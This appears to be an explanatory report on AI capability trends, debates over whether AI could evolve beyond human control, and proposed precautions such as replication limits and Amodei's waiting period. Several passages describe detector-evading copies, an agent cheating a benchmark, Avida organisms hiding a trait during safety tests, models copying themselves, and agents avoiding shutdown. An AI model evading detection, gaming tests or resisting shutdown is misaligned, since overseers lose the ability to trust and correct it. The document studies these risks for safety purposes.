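METR's trend mostly describes tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none of the models met the standard it expects of employees.

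Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that models handle in use at OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those found at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If real use improved as fast as METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. The exact factors are doubtful because the implied horizons are extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a model able to do a week's programming could do a week's work in any job.

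### The same two models on five scales

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The rate of complete takeovers therefore rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third.

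AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, and quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

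Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a less dramatic change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes two sets of tests, one of multi-stage attacks and one of searches for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

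| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 162 | 166 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's hard searches for weaknesses | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular's hardest ("Elite") searches | 0% | 0% |
| AISI's Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

Someone who saw only one row could conclude that hacking ability had stayed the same, roughly doubled or appeared suddenly, depending on the row. The index looks almost flat, but it has no natural unit, so four points could mean a small gain in usefulness or a large one. Zero Energy exaggerates the change because all its runs use the same network, and a model that is just good enough to find a way in once can probably do it repeatedly.

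A perfect score also hides any later progress. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't improve on GPT-6 Astra's record at Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168.

AISI's trend for hacking has also sped up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that task length was doubling every eight months, that it put the figure at 4.7 months in February 2026, and that later models did better than even the second estimate predicted.

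Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, changed almost as completely. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. Two scores 14 months apart aren't enough to tell whether the rise was sudden, because a steady climb of 6.6 percentage points a month would have had the same result. Any test whose problems are all about equally hard will go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved fairly quickly once AI reaches that level. METR's horizon moves more evenly because its tasks range from very short to very long.

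### Where the abilities came from

Companies produced most of these abilities by training large neural networks on human writing and code, with rapidly growing amounts of computation. The networks' ability to predict text improved steadily as computation grew. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation used in training, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Researchers can use this rule to predict the error, but not which abilities will appear as it falls.

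From late 2024, companies also relied much more on reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train models to reason at length before answering. Newsroom America credits this method with gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but notes that it is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to confirm. This may be why models have improved faster on METR's checkable tasks than in judgement.

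Reasoning models are the closest thing in the recent record to McCarthy's missing idea, but they seem to have changed the speed of progress more than its level. If the horizon grows tenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold, after two years it is nearly eight times as long as it would otherwise have been. Reaching the same length at the old rate would take about 19 more months. Because this lead builds up gradually, AI Impacts' method, which looks for sudden gains, could easily miss it. Spending on computation was also rising and may explain some of the faster progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a further increase in speed, and AI's own help is a likely cause.

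AI progress so far fits Moravec's gradual engineering best, although he expected it to happen in robots and the pace has been much faster than he imagined for minds. It didn't come from one breakthrough, because the transformer, larger training runs and reinforcement learning each contributed over several years. None of it resembles evolution from scratch either. Reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and keeps what works, but it adjusts a network that has already learned from human culture, and its variants don't copy themselves or compete for memory.

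### What can the record tell a forecaster?

A forecast that extends METR's trend depends on which period's growth rate it uses. If the trend reaches tasks of one work week in late 2026, another year at the average rate since 2019 would bring it to about 3.6 work weeks. The latest reported rate would bring it to 10 work weeks, and METR's January estimate of the rate since 2024 would bring it to 17. All three projections depend on the tasks remaining easy to check and on AI companies being able to keep increasing computation or find a substitute for it.

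The record is less useful for ruling out a jump, because AI progresses so fast that even a very large surprise may not count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. At the average rate since 2019, ten years of progress is almost 19 doublings, or growth of about 400,000-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon, so to count as a ten-year jump, its successor would have needed to finish tasks that take one person about 200 years of full-time work. A leap from one hour to one month would astonish most people, but it would equal only about four years of progress, which is less than the smallest jumps in Grace's count.

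Even the absence of ten-year jumps is only weak evidence that such jumps are unlikely. METR's original series includes 17 models that were the best of their time, and none of the 16 steps between them was anywhere near that large. But if each step had had a 17 per cent chance of being a ten-year jump, there would still have been a 5 per cent probability of seeing none. The true chance per step is surely much lower than 17 per cent, but the reasons for thinking so come more from other technologies and from theory than from these 16 steps. The chance could also change, because people did most of the research behind the earlier models and AI is doing a growing share of the work on the next ones.

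## Could evolving AI be dangerous before it is generally intelligent?

Evolving AI could be dangerous long before it is generally intelligent, because programs that copy themselves can do harm just by spreading. In April 2026, Müller and colleagues, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned that AI may soon be able to evolve outside human control. Their main critics agree that this would be dangerous, but think today's AI is more like a farm animal than a wild one.

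### Harm without superior intelligence

The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of far more intelligent animals. An infected dog may become aggressive and bite, which passes the virus on. Variants that happened to have this effect left more copies, so it persisted. Müller and colleagues use this example to show that one organism can manipulate another without being more intelligent, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

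People also have weaknesses that a simple program could exploit. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions the human appetite for sugar and the desire for affection and attention, which language models already appeal to. If one version of a chatbot makes its users reluctant to give it up, people will keep running it longer than an equally useful version that doesn't, even if nobody designed it to have that effect.

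Some organisms have done enormous harm without manipulating anything. Cyanobacteria released oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, which made much of the planet hostile to the organisms already living there. Programs need processors and electricity, which people also need. The HUN-REN Centre says that an efficient self-copying system will therefore "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival. That is too strong as a general rule, because the harm a self-copying program can do depends heavily on what it has access to. Tierra's programs, for example, filled all the memory they could reach, but this was only the memory of a simulated computer.

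Müller and colleagues also think researchers pay too much attention to general AI, which they call an arbitrary threshold. They think a more important milestone may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity. After that, its abilities could keep accumulating without a designer, even if it started far below the human level. A system that never reproduces doesn't evolve, however intelligent it is.

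This is a good reason to monitor the capacity to evolve separately from intelligence. But sustained evolution is hard to achieve, since digital organisms have usually evolved for a while and then stalled. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI still depends on people to maintain it and doesn't yet undergo open-ended evolution.

### Why AI might evolve faster than organisms

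An AI system can pass whatever it learns directly to the next version, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. Passing on acquired traits is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Developers can already store what a model has learned in an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour, and can merge two models into one.

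An evolving AI could also use code that others have written. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains. A language model might work out which function it needs to spread, find a program that performs it and add that program to its own code. This would save a lot of trial and error, though it would mostly give the AI functions that people had already invented.

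Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare these ways of adapting. Each member of a population chooses between two actions. In every generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chose it, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose it, because a lineage that always made the same choice would sooner or later die out. A lineage in which a share *f* choose the first action grows more slowly. Its average loss per generation, measured in the natural logarithm of its size, is

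*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.082, so the lineage falls behind by roughly 8 per cent per generation. With natural selection alone, the population improves only as members with the best behaviour outgrow the others. If one member in a million starts with that behaviour, its descendants will typically need about 170 generations to make up half the population, or about 250 if only one in a billion does.

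If each generation closes half the remaining gap between *f* and *p* by learning, and passes on what it has learned, the loss after four generations is less than 1 per cent of what it was. Lo and Zhao prove that agents that learn effectively enough adapt even faster if they also produce several variants of themselves and keep the best.

The same methods also lead a population to the wrong target faster. If the agents in the example judged their variants by how close they came to an even split, more searching would bring them to *f* = 0.5 sooner. Their scores would improve while they kept losing 8 per cent per generation. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such an error, though perhaps slowly. But selection favours only what reproduces best, which may not be what people want.

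### Does competition between companies favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that commercial and military competition is enough to subject AI to natural selection, even if it never escapes. AI products already meet the conditions for selection, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

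Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that has become part of its daily operations. The second is more likely to survive budget cuts. Or suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's AI has more options, so it may earn more. A careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because less careful developers may take its customers.

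He also expects millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. This is plausible for copies and small edits to code, but training a large new model takes months, so the model itself would change much more slowly.

In their 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet the conditions for selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and have killed, or kept from breeding, dogs that attacked people. This selection made the dogs less selfish. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, which they define by human control of reproduction. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" broadly enough to include breeding when he argues that it applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness as if the selection were blind.

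Boudry and Friederich hold that a process can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In typical biological evolution, small random changes accumulate in separate lines of descent, but AI developers make large deliberate changes, copy ideas from competitors and choose among the results with some foresight. The more developers do this, the less reason we have to expect the traits that blind selection usually produces.

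Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection. He argues that developers may formally be in charge, but competition limits what they can choose, and he concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". His example is the move from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that even their makers don't fully understand. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because the networks performed better. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition because customers, regulators and courts demanded it.

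Both sides can find examples, but aviation also shows when market selection is likely to improve safety. A crash is obvious, and the airline pays for it. But a company may not notice that it is becoming dependent on an AI system, and it may not pay for harm the system does to others. The domestication argument is therefore strongest for faults that customers can see and dislike, and much weaker for traits that harm people but help sell the product.

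Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, but they argue that the danger would come from what its breeders wanted. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill.

### Many users, many breeders

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think selection among AI models looks more like ecology than farming. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and change the model, so hobbyists and criminals do some of the selecting. The company may have chosen the model for its obedience, but a social media platform may prefer versions that hold users' attention, and a criminal may prefer versions that get past security filters.

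In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that domestication was hardly ever centralised. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without any long-term plan. Different breeders also wanted different things, so their choices were less likely to all lead to one selfish type. Boudry compares a platform that selects an addictive chatbot to a tobacco company, since the harm comes from a human desire for profit.

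Boudry is right that selection doesn't become blind just because there are many breeders. If people start every copy and decide which versions to keep, this is still the breeder scenario. But his comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring, because AI users may have more in common than dog owners did. Some owners wanted herding dogs and others wanted lapdogs, whereas almost any platform that sells advertising benefits from holding attention. Thousands of separate choices could then push AI in the same direction without anyone planning it. The result would also be hard to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

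### Breeding for intelligence

People have bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for intelligence, and Müller and colleagues argue that this narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in control. Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to manage, but the researchers expect selection for intelligence to make AI harder to manage.

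Boudry gives chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have improved them for decades, and the best now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He says a desire for dominance or self-preservation doesn't automatically come with intelligence; somebody has to program it, or it has to evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is too narrow an example to support this argument, because a chess program is skilled only at choosing moves, which doesn't help it persuade an operator or copy files to another computer. Developers now select AI agents for programming, planning and dealing with people, the same abilities an agent would need to escape. Müller and colleagues are therefore right that selecting for general ability can weaken control. Boudry is right that being able to escape is different from being inclined to, but he is probably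 wrong about where the inclination could come from. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so an agent could learn to avoid being switched off merely because this helped it finish its tasks. Boudry finds that argument speculative, and evolutionary theory alone can't settle the matter.

Programs can also multiply out of control without wanting anything. An error in an agent's instructions could make it start extra copies of itself, and if the copies have the same error, they can start more.

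### Judging a system by its behaviour

A breeder sees how an animal looks and behaves. Similarly, developers can test what a complex AI system does, but they can't yet read its full range of possible behaviour from its code and weights. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even breeding under human control could therefore go wrong, since tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

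Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If people then use the system 100 million times, they should expect about 1,000 disasters. More testing helps, but the failure may depend on circumstances that no tester thought of.

Boudry and Friederich had already considered this lack of transparency. They argue that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and that their selection was not blind in the sense that favours selfishness. They also admit that the results sometimes went badly wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Their argument therefore answers the claim that AI will become selfish, but not the claim that breeders may overlook something dangerous.

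An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only until the test is over. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Natural selection could produce such deception only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that when present models seem to deceive, they are mostly continuing a story as their training data suggests, and that companies retrain them when this happens.

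Selection can favour a misleading result before any system has a motive to mislead. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, one agent got a perfect score by cheating. The researchers caught the cheating because they could read the agent's code. If the change had been inside a neural network, they might have had only the score to go by.

### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine bred or wild?

Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario, because its agents get better at the programming they use to modify themselves. Boudry classifies it as breeding. People chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents become parents, and no agent can reproduce outside the experiment.

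Boudry has the better argument here. Under the definition Müller and colleagues use, selection in the ecosystem scenario must arise from an open environment, and a set of programming problems is not one. However, they are concerned about the direction of research, and a yes-or-no classification can't show how far a system has moved in that direction.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a related criticism. They find the distinction between breeding and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators, who need something they can measure. They propose asking whether a system can "become a lineage", and list five properties to check. Applied to three systems, their list gives this result:

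| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenLife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies | Yes, by itself | Yes, when the surrounding software picks a parent | No |
| Passes on changes | Yes | Yes | No, though each agent keeps its own memories |
| Source of variation | Random errors | Edits by a language model | Experience and changes to instructions |
| What decides success | Competition for memory and processor time | Programming tests | Money, which the researchers topped up |
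| Access to the outside world | None | Confined to the experiment | The internet |

Tierra is the most independent of the three, but its programs are simple and confined to a virtual computer. A system that combined Tierra's independence, the Darwin Gödel Machine's ability to improve code and OpenLife's internet access would be much closer to the ecosystem scenario than any of the three.

### What if AI went feral?

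A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. Both sides of the debate accept that AI would be dangerous if it did the same. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of competition without human control would produce AI that sought power and resisted being switched off. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI will go feral, either by accident or because somebody deliberately releases it.

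He also accepts one of Müller and colleagues' most worrying points, that imperfect control selects for programs that can escape it. For example, a million copies of a program might be on the internet, ten of them with a change that hides them from a detector. If the detector deletes 99.9 per cent of the others, about 1,000 ordinary copies survive along with all ten hidden ones, whose share rises from 0.001 per cent to about 1 per cent. A second sweep leaves about one ordinary copy and ten hidden ones. If the population then grows back, almost all its members will be able to evade the detector. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

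The two sides disagree about how bad this would be. Boudry expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and security software. A new virus may have an advantage at first, and some viruses change their own code, but defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. He expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral AI. He also thinks human extinction would require an AI that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

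The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it seems. Most computer viruses don't evolve because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, they reproduce without any source of variation. Decades of experience therefore show that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but not that they could keep up with programs that adapt by themselves. The comparison with parasites has a different weakness. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies out too, but a competitor for the same resources can wipe out its rivals and survive. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. That competition could protect people, but only if the domesticated systems were capable enough and remained under control.

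Feral AI could do great harm if people had to fight it permanently, even if it never threatened them with extinction. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated. A feral AI that only stole money and computing time might persist as long as the other diseases.

The other disagreement is about how near this is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argued that the feral scenario is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from Steels's academy, warns of a "Wuhan moment", in which AI agents unintentionally endanger the world and nobody can stop them quickly. Boudry calls the comparison overblown because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for millions of years, whereas all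 AI so far has developed under human control. Müller and colleagues answer that they meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans, and that stricter rules might have blocked those routes.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI models have copied themselves to other computers in tests, but say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". For evolution to occur, the copies would have to differ from one another, so that selection could favor some over others, and keep reproducing without people's help. Self-copying removes one obstacle to the ecosystem scenario but gives little indication of when the others will be overcome.

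Their case for acting now rests mainly on caution. They argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and some experts think AI evolution could cause human society to collapse. They also cite the fact that Hendrycks shares their intuition. This is weak evidence about timing, because all of them start from the same theory and none has a measured rate to extrapolate. But precautions may be worthwhile even if the danger is distant, and Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal.

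### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have considered a different possibility, in which humans and AI eventually evolve as one, a major transition like the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit on which selection can act. Writing and computers may be examples of the first kind, and a merger of humans and AI would be an example of the second.

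Even complete dependence on AI would not be enough for such a merger. Selection could act on a person and an AI as a unit only if they reproduced together in some sense. This might happen if children inherited a version of their parents' AI and families with some versions had more children than families with others. At present, people and AI models reproduce separately and at very different speeds.

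Such a unit might be safer than feral AI if each partner did well only when the other did. An AI that could still spread faster by neglecting its human partner would threaten the merger. Even a successful merger might leave people much less independent than they are now, just as mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

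## How much warning would each scenario give, and which precautions fit it?

A dangerous ability that grows steadily could give years of warning. One that accelerates would give much less, and one that depends on a single missing part might give none. People can often foresee what kind of trouble evolution will cause, but predicting when is hard. Most of the precautions proposed in 2026 suit only one route to general AI. Rules that slow AI companies have little effect on programs that copy themselves elsewhere, and limits on copying don't stop a company from building a dangerous system.

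### Ten doublings from danger

Suppose researchers first notice a dangerous ability when it is at about a thousandth of the level at which it could do serious harm. It would reach that level after about ten doublings, which multiply it by 1,024. If each doubling takes 7 months, researchers have about 70 months of warning. If the first takes 7 months and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, as in the feedback model with *r* = 2, they have about 23 months.

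| Ability, as a share of the critical level | Months left if growth is steady | Months left if growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 23 |
| 0.4% | 56 | 11 |
| 3% | 35 | 3.5 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.3 |

At first, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. The first doubling takes equally long in both. The second takes 7 months in one and 5 in the other, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. But by then the accelerating ability is less than a year from the critical level. A government that needs a year to pass and enforce a law could wait until a steadily growing ability had reached 30 per cent of that level. If growth was accelerating, the government would have to start before the ability reached 0.4 per cent, when it would probably still look harmless.

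Someone who notices the ability two doublings late loses 14 of the 70 months of warning under steady growth, but 12 of the 23 under accelerating growth. If serious harm is possible at a quarter of the assumed level, the warning is also 14 months shorter than expected under steady growth, but only about three weeks shorter under accelerating growth, because the last doublings are so short. So if progress might be accelerating, looking for early signs is more useful than working out exactly where the danger begins.

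Real progress may not match either column. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear. If the doublings in the example sped up by 90 per cent once, after the second doubling, the total time would fall from 70 months to about 43. A single change of pace can therefore cut a forecaster's warning by more than two years, even without explosive feedback.

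### When tests show nothing

Now suppose the ability needs ten parts, and researchers complete one every 7 months. The work still takes 70 months, but if the ability doesn't work until every part is in place, tests of it will score zero until the end. Someone with a list of the parts could count the finished ones and estimate the time left, but nobody, including Clune, has a complete list for general AI.

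The timing of evolution can be even harder to predict. If innovations arrive by chance at a constant rate, as replicators may have done in the 2024 soup, a long plateau doesn't mean the next innovation is any closer. If the average wait is 70 months, then after 70 months without an innovation, the average remaining wait is still 70 months.

Even when nobody knows the rate of innovation, a plateau is useful evidence about it. If innovations came every 40 months on average, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years, so ten years without one suggest that the rate is lower than that. But this inference holds only while conditions stay the same. If a hundred people each ran an independent copy of a world with an average wait of 70 months, the expected wait for the first innovation in any of them would be about three weeks. A decade without innovations in one laboratory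 is therefore poor reassurance once many people run its software. Larger worlds, which gave Bejjani and colleagues steadier results, may also shorten the wait.

### What people can foresee about evolution

People can often predict what kinds of things will evolve, even if not the details. Parasites appeared among Barricelli's numbers and in Tierra, so anyone who builds a world where programs can use one another's code should expect them. But nobody could have known beforehand that Tierra's parasites would be 45 instructions long, or in which generation they would appear.

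The same is true of loopholes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of examples from researchers. One group used evolution to repair faulty software, and scored each program by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, and got a perfect score because its empty output matched the missing answers. In a competition at a game like noughts and crosses, on a board without edges, one evolved player made moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board, crashed and lost.

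The case most relevant to safety comes from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, who wanted to keep digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population's replication rate rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs found only in the test environment. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main world. The rate levelled off for a time but began to rise again, because organisms had evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. Some of them passed the test by luck and reproduced quickly afterwards.

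These are anecdotes, chosen because they surprised people, so they can't show how often evolution finds a loophole. But Ofria's experiment shows that a population can evolve to pass a safety test without any organism understanding that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich doubted that deception could evolve unless many generations of selfish behaviour went unnoticed, but Ofria was watching for the unwanted trait, and by removing organisms that showed it, he favoured those that hid it.

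*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control in any search that keeps inventing, whether or not it uses evolution. People use such a search to get results they couldn't have thought of, which makes it hard to guarantee in advance that the results will be safe. POET's inventions, for example, were harmless only because it couldn't invent anything except obstacle courses.

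Researchers could ease this tension by letting programs evolve freely in isolation and inspecting each one before using it elsewhere. Inspection works well for a short program or a proof that a computer can check, but less well for a large neural network, because its makers can't yet tell what it might do by inspecting it. General AI would probably be closer to the large network.

### Precautions for systems that evolve

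Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment is meant to detect the conditions for evolution before a population has evolved anything dangerous. They would add it to the checks developers already make for dangerous abilities, bias and deception. The assessment examines a model, together with the software around it, for the five properties they list: replication, persistence of changes, variation, selection and access to the outside world.

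They cite Continual Harness as an example of why this is becoming urgent. In it, an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, and can also update the underlying model. But almost any commercial AI agent has persistence, variation and selection in some form, because its developer keeps what sells and changes the rest. An assessment that counted all five properties equally would therefore raise alarms about ordinary products. Replication and access without human approval are much better signs that a system is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

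Rana and Singh's proposed conditions for release concentrate on these two. A system could not acquire cloud computers on its own or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in isolation, and an independent party would log its riskiest actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also have to show that they could shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions.

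Imperfect limits on replication can still stop a program from spreading. Suppose an escaped program makes an average of 1.2 copies of itself before somebody deletes it, so its numbers grow by a fifth each generation. If tighter checks on cloud accounts reduce the average to 0.8, a single escape leads to about five programs, including the first, before the line dies out. The limits also reduce the number of chances to evolve a way round them. If one copy in a million can evade the checks, one would appear in only about one escape in 200,000. But its descendants could then grow at the old rate, so limits are most effective before a program has spread widely.

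For a program that is already widespread, records of lineage would be more useful. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models. If an adapter had a dangerous fault, its developer could then look up every system that inherited it. People who alter published models at home probably wouldn't keep these records, and criminals certainly wouldn't. The records would therefore be most complete for the companies that need the least watching, though they also run the most capable systems.

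*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that checking each update on its own is not enough, because variation, selection and inheritance can turn a local failure into a lasting one. If each update has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a safeguard intact, the chance that the safeguard still works after 100 updates is only 37 per cent. The paper recommends that someone independent verify and authorise updates, and that developers be able to trace a fault and restore an earlier state. It leaves open how to keep such checks trustworthy when the AI systems that judge the updates are changing too.

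### Amodei's waiting period

For engineered AI, the main proposals of late 2026 would slow progress or stop it at agreed points. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the most advanced AI.

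Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

During the wait, research continues with the previous model. If AI's research ability doubles every 7 months, a model from 60 days earlier is about 18 per cent less capable, so the wait slows research only a little. If it doubles every month, the earlier model is a quarter as capable. The wait therefore slows research most when progress is fastest. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction in check by absorbing neutrons.

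However, the total delay may be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a computer model of takeoff to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are similar, but they aren't independent, since both rely on models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Amodei had hoped that slower progress might bring an extra year or two. Even if the true delays were twice as long as estimated, his waiting period alone would not achieve that.

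Olle Häggström, another critic, thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge should stop. This objection is strong if the threshold will stay invisible whatever researchers do, but weaker if they can use the extra time to make it visible, for instance by learning to tell what a neural network might do. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough for this. He wants a pause and an agreement with China, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

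The wait would also give a model's makers two or three months to study each significantly more capable model before it helped to build a successor, even if its new ability had surprised them. The estimates of delay leave out this advantage. Few other precautions are much use when adding one missing part causes a jump that nobody expected. But the wait restricts only AI research, so it wouldn't prevent the new model from doing harm in other ways, such as by breaking into computers.

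### Limits on ability, and how to measure it

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue that AI companies should keep building smarter AI but deliberately agree on limits to how far it may surpass people. They think even perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. Crossing each limit would require showing that safeguards were good enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a fair criticism of the proposal's principles, which don't include a number, but OpenAI has suggested a way to choose one.

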